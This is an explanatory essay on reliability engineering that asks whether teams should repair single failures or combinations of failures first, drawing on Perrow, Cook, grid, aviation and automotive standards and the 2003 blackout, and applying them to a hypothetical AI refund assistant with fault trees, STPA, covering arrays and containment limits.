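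A tanker accident described in the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* shows how hard such interactions are to foresee. The tanker scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil leaked into the pump room, warmed and thinned, seeped past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated, and exploded. A team listing pairs of failures would have had no reason to connect the hull with the engine room, since only their proximity linked them.

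The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that dangerous systems such as hospitals and power plants have so many layers of defence that "single point failures are not enough" to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe occurs when several small failures combine. Such failures are present all the time, and people regard them as minor because none can do much harm by itself.

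If Cook is right, a team that lists single failures is looking in the wrong place. In the last row of the earlier table, where checks stop 99% of the losses from single failures but none of those from pairs, pairs cause about 20 times as much loss as single failures do. Repairing every serious single failure would then reduce the total loss by only a few percent, not counting the losses from pairs that the repairs also prevent.

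Perrow's own view of how often these failures happen favours the third premise. In his article, he calls system accidents rare and component failures "vastly more frequent". He also doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. So some of the worst disasters don't support the claim that unforeseen interactions between small failures cause most of the harm. But Perrow's argument doesn't depend on frequency, because even a rare interaction can cause a catastrophe.

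Cook's claim is too strong if he means it as a universal rule. Kuhn and colleagues mention the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because its horizontal velocity was higher than its predecessor's and a program couldn't convert the number. They also describe the USS Yorktown, a US warship that was disabled when a zero in one database field crashed its network. Cook could reply that the lack of protection against a bad number was a second failure in each case. But if any missing protection counts as a failure, every accident has several causes by definition, and the claim no longer helps a team decide where to look.

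His claim is more useful for describing systems that people have defended for a long time. The refund assistant isn't one of them, because it has only one checking model, which misses the old policy page half the time for late returns. The assistant's memory allows complex interactions, since a decision in March can affect a different customer in June. But its coupling is loose, because a refund can wait a day while an employee reviews it. By contrast, the network in the Cloudflare outage sent a new file to every machine every few minutes, which left almost no time to notice a bad one.

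### What remains after testing

Testing tends to find single faults first because they show up whenever the faulty component runs. As teams repair them, combined failures should make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

The simple model with equal failures predicts the opposite. After ten repairs, 30 failure modes are left, with 0.3 single failures and 435 × 0.0001 = 0.0435 pairs a week. A pair would now have to do about seven times the harm of a single failure, up from about five, for pairs to do as much total harm as single failures, because each remaining failure has fewer others to coincide with.

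The objection works only if some failures are harmless alone and so escape repair. Suppose 20 of the 40 modes each cause one unit of loss when they occur. The other 20 cause no loss alone, but any two of them together cause one unit. The expected weekly loss from the first group is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The second group has 190 pairs, with an expected weekly loss of 190 × 0.0001 = 0.019. Repairing the whole first group leaves only the losses from pairs, but it cuts the total by 91%, from 0.219 to 0.019. Working on single failures first was right for this system, but it would be wrong to keep ranking modes by the loss each causes alone, because that expected loss is zero for all 20 that remain.

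Evidence on whether real systems develop this way is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in released products to need more conditions than failures found during development, but they found no clear difference. The recalled medical devices were already on sale, yet their failures were easier to trigger than those in the NASA system, which was still in testing. Kuhn's later slides note that the most complex failures came from the programs with the most users. The NASA database had tens of testers, while the browser and the server had tens of millions of users. He asks whether failures need more conditions as people find and remove the simpler faults, but the comparison can't show this because the programs differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues found that most failures in mature systems needed several events, but they had no failures from the same systems' early years for comparison.

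Attackers create a similar problem even in a new system. The misread date and the skipped check coincide by chance in 50 requests a month, but a customer who discovers the combination can produce it every time by paying in euros and writing an ambiguous date. Multiplying the two small probabilities then no longer predicts how often the pair occurs, and the loss depends on how many such requests the attacker sends before somebody notices. Attackers will presumably use a single failure if they can find one, since it takes less work, so repairing the single failures still makes an attack harder. But against an attacker, the team has no reason to treat a pair as a hundred times less likely than a single failure just because the two faults rarely coincide by accident.

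### What one repair removes

The fourth premise is the best answer to many of these objections. If a combined failure needs two faults, removing either one prevents it. Cook himself writes that each of the small failures behind a catastrophe is necessary to cause it.

If the refund team repaired 10 of its 40 failure modes, it would remove 345 of the 780 possible pairs (44%) and 5,820 of the 9,880 possible triples (59%) without examining any of them. With its actual budget of five repairs, it would remove 185 pairs (24%) and 3,335 triples (34%).

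Repairing the most likely failures does even better. Suppose five modes each have a 5% chance of occurring in a week and the other 35 each have a 1% chance. The team should expect about 0.172 pairs of failures a week, including 0.1125 that involve at least one of the five common modes. Repairing those five removes 24% of the possible pairs but 65% of the pairs expected to occur.

The results of Li, Sudarsanam and Frey suggest a similar advantage to repairing failures that are harmful alone. If ten of the 40 modes are harmful alone, there are 45 pairs with two harmful members, 300 with one and 435 with none. At their rates of 33%, 4.5% and 0.5%, about 15, 14 and 2 of these pairs would interact. Repairing the ten harmful modes would remove about 29 of the 31 interacting pairs. This estimate is optimistic for a system with checks, for the reason given above, but it shows how much the order of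 repairs can matter.

A team deals with a harmful pair of faults by repairing one of them or by adding something that stops their joint effect. So even someone who thinks that combinations cause most of the harm will end up with a list of single repairs. The disagreement is about whether a fault's rank on that list should depend only on the harm it does alone or also on the combinations it takes part in.

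This difference matters when faults are harmless alone, as the misread date and the skipped check are. Repairing other faults doesn't remove this pair, and a team that always repairs whatever does the most harm alone will reach these two last. The pairs it removes before then may all be ones that never mattered.

A repair may only make a failure rarer. If it halves the failure's probability, it halves the expected number of pairs that include that failure, but each of those pairs can still occur.

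The repaired fault may also have been hiding another one. Standard models of software reliability assume that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. This assumption fails when one fault masks another, as when repairing the payment program exposed the wrong refunds from the old policy page. The fourth premise therefore holds for faults that do harm together, but not for those that cancel each other out.

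Finally, Cook doubts that preventing a repeat of the last accident achieves much, because the mixture of small failures in a system changes constantly and the same combination is very unlikely to recur. This is a good objection to repairs that block only the last step of one accident. It is a weaker objection to repairing a fault that is common or sits in a component that every request uses, because that fault can be part of many combinations.

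### Repairs that cause failures

Every repair changes the system, and the change may cause a new failure. Cook warns that new technology meant to eliminate frequent, minor failures can make rare, severe ones possible. Because these severe failures are rare, the team may make several more changes before the first failure happens, and then can't easily tell which change caused it. He also thinks that fixes made after an accident usually make the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

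Perrow makes the same point about safety devices. Dulac and colleagues describe how, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never recovered. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. In AI, Anthropic exposed a compiler bug when it removed a workaround that seemed unnecessary.

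These cases prove that a repair can cause a worse failure, but they don't show how often this happens, because people rarely write about the repairs that worked. Cook claims that remedies usually make systems more dangerous, but he gives no figures. Supporting that claim would require a count of remedies with and without bad effects.

Even without a count, the team can calculate how much a new fault would have to cost to cancel the benefit of the repair. Stopping the double payments saves $800 a month. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the repair introduces a new fault in the payment program. That fault would have to cost $16,000 a month to cancel the savings. Most new bugs would cost far less. But if the new fault deleted the $200,000 customer database once a year, it would cost almost $16,700 a month, and the expected loss would exceed the savings. So the fifth premise is weakest when a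 repair, even a small one, touches a component that can do a lot of damage.

The kind of repair matters too. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but object that he considers no other way of making a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate components that don't need to be connected, and these changes often reduce complexity. By this standard, deleting the old policy page and removing the payment program's permission to delete records are the best repairs available to the refund team. A second checking model may still be worth having, but it is riskier because it adds a component with its own failures and new connections to the others.

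### When to follow the rule

The rule works best for a fairly new system in which single failures still do visible harm and rarely occur together. The refund assistant is such a system. The old policy page alone costs $3,200 a month, not counting the errors the memory repeats. Deleting the page takes a few minutes, adds nothing to the system and removes all 39 pairs that include it. As a rough test, a team can look at its last 20 or 30 incidents. If it usually finds no other failure present at the same time, and no known catastrophe could result from just two failures, single failures are very probably the right place to start.

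The rule becomes unreliable in five situations:

- **Most single failures no longer cause losses.** This happens in systems with several layers of checks, and in any system after enough rounds of repair. What remains on the list are failures with low scores, and their scores contain almost no information about the harm they could do together.
- **Failures come in clusters.** If one failure is usually accompanied by two or more others, pairs are at least as numerous as single failures. The team should look for the shared cause and rank that.
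- **A combination could cause a loss that the owner can't survive or repair.** Its expected loss may then exceed that of all the single failures together, even if it is very unlikely.
- **Someone gains from producing the combination.** Accidental frequencies then tell the team very little about the future.
- **The repair adds connections or touches a component that can do great damage.** The new failures may cost more than the old one.

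A broken safeguard belongs near the top of the list in all of these cases and in the new system too. Yuan and colleagues found that faulty safeguards of this kind contributed to 44 of 48 catastrophes, and that many of the faults were obvious enough to spot by reading the code.

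## Which combinations to examine next, and how to limit those nobody foresaw

After five repairs, the refund team still has 35 failure modes, which make 595 pairs. Power companies, aircraft makers and car makers have had the same problem for decades, with far more parts. Their rules specify which combinations engineers must examine and where they may stop.

### Where grids, aircraft and cars draw the line

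Grid planners follow a rule called N−1, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working after it loses any one of them. In North America, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from the grid reliability body NERC, requires the grid to stay stable without a cascade after the loss of a single generator, line or transformer. With few exceptions, operators may not cut off other customers to achieve this. They then adjust the grid, for example by shifting production between power plants, so that it can survive the next loss.

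Planners also have to check what happens if a second element fails after those adjustments. For a few pairs, they must assume that operators have no time to adjust anything: a short circuit and a failed safeguard (either a breaker that sticks or a protection device with no backup), or two neighbouring lines that can fail from a common cause because they share towers. For most other losses in quick succession, planners only have to study the worst cases. If a study shows a cascade, they must consider remedies but don't have to adopt any.

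ITC Holdings, which owns transmission lines in the Midwest, calls accurate simulation of a cascade "extremely difficult" in its *LV Planning Criteria 2020* (2023). Its planners therefore count the elements that shut off after the first event, and treat three or more as a cascade.

The rule for large aircraft is stricter about single failures. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), issued by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, prohibits any single failure from being catastrophic, meaning that it would kill several people and usually destroy the plane. Catastrophic combinations of failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that none is expected during the whole operating life of all planes of that type. The encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives the usual figure as less than once in a billion flight hours.

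The FAA's 2022 proposal for this rule counted a set of events as a single failure unless the manufacturer could show that they were independent. If one bad batch of seals could disable two pumps, the plane would have to survive the loss of both, however rarely that happens.

Until 2024, the rules allowed planes in which a hidden failure could combine with one more failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers now have to show that further protection against such a pair is impractical, that the probabilities of the hidden failures being present add up to no more than 1 in 1,000, and that a catastrophe would remain "remote" even with one of them present.

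These limits rule out some pairs of failures that would rarely occur together. Suppose a hidden failure is present on one flight in 20, and a second failure that would then destroy the plane occurs once in 100 million flight hours. Together they cause a crash once in two billion hours, which is rare enough. But on one flight in 20, the second failure alone would destroy the plane, and safety depends on an estimate that nobody can test. The new rule forbids this design because one in 20 is far above the limit of one in 1,000.

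Car makers follow ISO 26262, which generally deals with combinations of no more than two faults. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page from the engineering software company Ansys, defines a dual-point failure as one in which two independent faults together violate a safety goal. The usual example is a fault in a part combined with a fault in the mechanism that should protect against it. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) report in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* that ISO 26262 treats failures involving more than two faults as safe unless the car's safety concept requires otherwise.

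Schmid and colleagues used this limit to check the logic that switches a self-driving BMW from its main control system to a backup. They used model checking, in which a program checks the states that a model of the system can reach. Limiting the number of faults and the depth of the search made this feasible. They found failures that they believed other analyses would have missed. They assumed that no common cause would disable both control systems, and engineers have to establish that separately.

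ISO 26262 also leaves out harm from parts that work as designed. Its volume on safety analysis, ISO (2018), covers dependent failures but not "nominal performance", so a working camera that can't see through fog is outside its scope. ISO 21448 covers such limitations. Some combinations don't fit clearly under either standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens, a hardware fault, that lets moisture condense inside a sensor.

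### What the 2003 blackout shows about these rules

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some places had no power for two days.

At 12:15, bad input data disabled a tool that the regional grid operator used to monitor the network. At 13:31, a generating unit in Ohio shut down. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm system failed in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy. After 15:05, several of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. The blackout started just after 16:00.

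N−1 works only if operators notice the first loss and adjust the grid before the next one, and without alarms they may not. NERC's present list of single failures covers generators, lines and transformers, but not alarm systems or monitoring tools. The line failures also had a common cause, since the same company was responsible for trimming the trees. Today's standard lists shared towers, shared land, gas pipelines and storms as common causes, but planners would have to add poor tree trimming themselves.

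The aircraft rule would have drawn engineers' attention to the alarm system, because it could fail without anyone noticing, and required them to limit how long such a failure could last. An analyst who followed the car standard would have considered the loss of a line together with the loss of the alarms, but would probably not have added the failure of the monitoring tool or the generator. That omission may not have mattered, because it isn't clear that all four failures were necessary for the blackout.

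These rules help only if companies follow them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the 2003 blackout could have been prevented, and its first recommendation was to make compliance with the reliability rules mandatory. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and says that blaming a tree for touching a line "serves no useful purpose".

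For the refund team, having a list that includes the safeguards, the alarms and the people who respond to them matters more than whether to stop at combinations of two failures or three.

### Choosing pairs for the refund assistant

A team can choose pairs by starting with the highest-ranked single failures. These are also the most likely to interact, if failures behave like the factors that Li, Sudarsanam and Frey studied. Fixing a failure also removes every pair that includes it, so this method is mainly useful for serious failures that the team can't rule out.

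The loss of the customer database is one of these. The team can take away the payment program's permission to delete records, but an employee might still delete them by mistake. Suppose this happens once in 50 months, and nightly backups reduce the loss from $200,000 to almost nothing. The pair to examine is then a deletion and a broken backup. Nobody notices a broken backup until they need it, so the loss depends on how often someone tests it. If backups break with a probability of 2% a month and an employee tests them monthly, they are broken about 1% of the time:

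0.02 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $40 a month

With yearly tests, they are broken about 11% of the time, and the expected loss is $440 a month.

Another way is to look for shared resources. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) uses the term "fault-containment region" for a set of subsystems that share a resource and that a single fault can affect. The team can list what its components share and damage each resource on purpose in a test copy of the assistant:

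| Shared resource | What depends on it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy index | Drafting and checking models | Add an outdated page |
| Underlying language model | Drafting and checking models | Use a version that misreads 03/04 |
| Provider's servers | Drafting and checking models | Make every call time out |
| Memory of past decisions | Drafting model in all later requests | Store ten wrong precedents |

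Each test can reveal many pairs of failures, but not unrelated faults that coincide, such as the misread date and the skipped check. The team may also overlook a shared resource, as grid planners might overlook tree trimming.

The team can also work backwards from the outcome it most wants to avoid. A fault tree does this with AND and OR gates, as In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* explains. For late returns, a wrong refund requires a wrong draft and a failed check. The draft can be wrong because of the old policy page (P), a misread date (M) or a wrong precedent in memory (R). The check can fail because of the old page or because the program skips the date check (S). With + for OR and × for AND:

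Wrong refund = (P + M + R) × (P + S)

= P×P + P×S + M×P + M×S + R×P + R×S

= P + M×S + R×S

P×P is just P. The other terms with P drop out because the old page is enough by itself. (This ignores the half of the cases in which the checking model notices the conflict.) The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets. They include a pair the team hadn't considered, a wrong precedent combined with a skipped date check. Deleting the page and fixing the date check would together block every route in the tree.

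A fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought of, and they are usually failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, can also find harm when every component works correctly. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid. The shop doesn't want to refund a purchase twice.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they receive. The assistant orders payments and sees the payment program's confirmations. Employees can also issue refunds, through a separate system.
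3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, or to take it at the wrong time. Ordering a refund is unsafe if the customer has already received one.
4. Work out how this could happen. A customer writes to the assistant and then phones the shop. The assistant and an employee each approve a valid refund, and neither can see the other's decision.

The customer gets $160 instead of $80, although nobody made a mistake and no program has a bug. Numbering the refunds within the assistant wouldn't help, because the employee's refund goes through another system. The shop needs a refund record that both systems share. Similarly, an STPA of the Ohio grid would have shown the control-room staff as controllers and the alarms as their feedback.

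STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the team still has to rank them. Its diagram can also be incomplete, for example if the team forgets that employees issue refunds too.

### Testing many settings in a few runs

The euro customer's refund went wrong only under a combination of conditions: a foreign currency, an ambiguous date and a late return. Suppose the team has ten such conditions, each of which can be on or off. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, but six runs can cover every pair of conditions in all four states: both on, both off, and each one on without the other.

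| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |

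Each setting is on in a different set of three of the first five runs, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets overlap, because three plus three is more than five, so any two settings are both on in at least one run. Because no two sets are the same, each setting is also on in some run where the other is off. Both are off in the last run.

Such a table, called a covering array, works because a single run tests 45 pairs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, report on eight pilot projects at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, where the method lowered testing costs by about 20% and improved coverage by 20 to 50%. In a separate avionics trial, engineers generated 47,040 test cases in 75 seconds and found every defect they had planted. The pilot results come from a joint project with NIST, which develops software for the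 method, and better coverage doesn't necessarily mean that testers find more faults.

The six runs might miss the euro customer's refund, because it needs three conditions at once. The runs cover 90 of the 120 possible sets of three settings with all three turned on together, so whether they catch the refund depends on which columns the team uses for currency, date and late return. For stronger testing, Kuhn and colleagues recommend arrays that cover combinations of three to six settings, but these need more runs.

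A language model can respond differently to the same request, so each run must be repeated. If a pair of conditions causes a wrong refund only 10% of the time, the rule of three gives about 30 repeats per run. That makes 180 test requests, still far fewer than the roughly 30,000 needed to test all combinations. When a run fails, the team also needs follow-up tests to find out which of the 45 pairs was responsible.

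A six-run covering array would also have covered every pair of Liu's five agent components, but Liu needed all 32 subsets to measure the size of each interaction. Covering arrays are better for teams that only want to know whether something breaks.

Covering arrays also suit conditions better than faults. Each of the first five runs turns on six settings. If those settings were faults, the assistant would probably crash or refuse everything before an interesting pair had any effect. The team should therefore inject faults two at a time.

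Tests of this kind on AI systems seem to be rare. Kong and colleagues made several agents faulty at once for the AEGIS dataset, but mainly to produce examples for failure attribution. For self-driving cars, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* presents a fault injection toolkit and a taxonomy that includes a category for "synergistic" sensor faults. In *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, AWS recommends injecting lost messages, handoff timeouts and corrupted context into multi-agent systems. AWS notes that such breakdowns involve more than one failing component, but its steps don't include injecting two faults together.

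The refund team could start by turning off one safeguard and injecting a fault that the safeguard normally catches. For example, if the team turns off the date check and sends 30 requests with misread dates, it will learn whether anything else stops the refunds and how much the shop loses if nothing does.

### Limiting combinations that nobody listed

The team will miss some combinations whatever it does. Suppose X stands for all the routes to a wrong refund that nobody has thought of. If the shop limits how much the assistant can pay out in a day, a very large loss also requires the limit to fail, which we can call L:

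Very large loss = (P + M×S + R×S + X) × L

The limit adds a condition to every route, including the unknown ones in X, so containment measures don't require a list of combinations. But they must be independent of the faults they contain. For example, a limit gives much less protection if the drafting model can change it.

There is little evidence on how well such measures work in AI systems. Paul and Nandy (2026) give the most specific figures in *Compound AI System Reliability*, a set of workshop slides based on 150 production incidents and on fault injection in a system with six components. They report reductions of 89% from circuit breakers, 92% from typed interfaces (which accept only data in a fixed format) and 64% from isolation, but these percentages variously refer to cascades, failures at boundaries and silent declines in quality. The figures are unconfirmed because the slides don't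 show how many incidents each number is based on or how the comparison groups were matched.

**Isolation** keeps a fault within one part of the system. The shop could start a new memory whenever its refund policy changes, so that decisions under the old rule never become precedents under the new one. But other components can then no longer use information held in the isolated part. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* describes the same trade-off in cars, where a shut-off region can't harm the rest but no longer does its job. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the system with a shared message pool recovered more easily from missing information, so separating agents can also remove a source of corrections.

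Narrow permissions make some outcomes impossible, provided that the program enforcing them works. A payment program without permission to delete records can't delete the database, whatever combination of bugs it has. The new risk is that a legitimate task fails for lack of permission, and a busy employee gets around this by sharing an administrator's password.

Permissions are especially useful when other companies' agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments without a common authority. The shop has less control over other agents in each successive setting, but it can always restrict what its own payment program accepts.

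**Spending and rate limits** cap the loss per day. If the assistant issues about 6,000 refunds a month at $80 each, it normally pays out about $16,000 a day. With a limit of $24,000, an unforeseen combination can cost at most $8,000 on an average day, or $16,000 if the shop takes two days to notice. But the limit doesn't stop slow losses, such as a hundred wrong payments a month, because they add less than $270 a day. It can also block honest customers when refund requests rise after Christmas, and an attacker could use it up to stop everyone else's refunds.

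**Circuit breakers** in software stop calls to a component after too many errors and try again later. This prevents the floods of retries that can keep an overloaded service down. Ordinary ones don't react to wrong answers that look normal, so the old policy page would never trigger one. They can also cut off a healthy component or fail to cut off a faulty one. The safety goals for the BMW system that Schmid and colleagues checked cover both errors. The switching logic must activate a working backup within 200 milliseconds and must not turn off the driving function by mistake. Grid planners also have to examine stuck breakers, because breakers can fail.

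**Staged release** exposes a small share of users to a change first. Cloudflare's oversized file did so much damage because it reached the whole network within minutes. However, a small stage takes a long time to detect rare failures. If 5% of requests, about 17 a day, go to a new version of the refund assistant, the team needs 18 days without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. During that time both versions are running, and if they share a memory, the new version's mistakes can become precedents for the old one, so the other 95% of customers are no longer protected.

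**Making one change at a time** lets the team see what each change did, which OpenAI couldn't easily do after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A change made alone can still interact with an existing fault, as when Anthropic's routine load-balancing change made an older routing bug far worse. The method also delays repairs. If deleting the old page has to wait a week, the shop loses about another $750.

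Monitoring final outcomes catches failures that component health checks miss. Paul and Nandy describe a system that searched documents and wrote answers from them. After engineers rebuilt its search index, the F1 score of its answers, which measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Every component passed its health checks, and nobody noticed the drop for 11 days.

The refund team can have an employee check a random sample of 300 paid refunds a month, which costs $900 at $3 each. If 40 of the 6,000 refunds are wrong, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. Watching the share of requests that the assistant approves wouldn't reveal the errors, because 40 extra approvals raise it by only 0.4 percentage points, less than it normally varies from month to month. If the employee checks refunds against the old policy page, the wrong ones will look correct,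 so the employee needs to get the policy from its owner.

### An order of action for the refund team

The team should begin the audit before it repairs anything, so that it has a baseline. It can then make its five repairs in this order:

| Day | Repair | Expected saving a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the payment program's permission to delete records | About $4,000, very uncertain |
| 1 | Delete the old policy page and the precedents based on it | At least $3,200 |
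| 3 | Add a daily spending limit | Unknown |
| 5 | Make the date check work for foreign currencies | $4,000 |
| 7 | Give each refund its own number to prevent double payments | $800 |

The team removes the permission first because later repairs change the payment program, and a new bug there could otherwise delete the database. The team can delete the old page the same day, since both repairs only remove something and their side effects would look different. The spending limit comes next because it caps the damage if one of the remaining repairs goes wrong.

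For the next release, the team should turn to combinations:

1. Test the safeguards. Send each one 30 requests that it should stop, and restore the database from a backup. If a safeguard stops all 30, it probably misses fewer than 10% of such requests.
2. Damage each of the four shared resources and send 30 requests each time. As in ITC Holdings' rule, treat the result as a cascade if three or more other components fail.
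3. Draw fault trees for the two worst outcomes, and use STPA on the decision to pay. Two people can do this in a few days.
4. Run the six-row covering array 30 times with ten conditions that vary between requests.

With four safeguards besides the backup, this takes 420 test requests. Sending 30 requests for each of the 595 remaining pairs would take 17,850. The team should add a test for every real incident and review the whole set each quarter, as AWS recommends.

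In between, the team can keep repairing single failures from the top of its list. It should move more of its effort to combinations if it sees any of these signs:

- The audit finds much more loss than the list explains. Before the repairs, the old page and the double payments account for 50 wrong refunds a month, or $4,000. If the audit finds 15 wrong refunds among 900 over three months, the best estimate is 100 a month, or $8,000, and the 95% range is about $4,500 to $13,200. The rest must come from combinations or from single failures that are missing from the list.
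- A safeguard fails its test. Any fault that it should have caught may already be causing losses, so the team should examine those pairs first.
- A repair saves much less than expected, or losses rise after it. Another fault may cause the same harm, or the repaired fault may have been hiding one.
- Two faults coincide more often than they should. Two independent faults that each affect 1% of requests have only a 2% chance of meeting four or more times in a month. If they do, the team should look for a common cause or for a customer who has learned to produce the combination.
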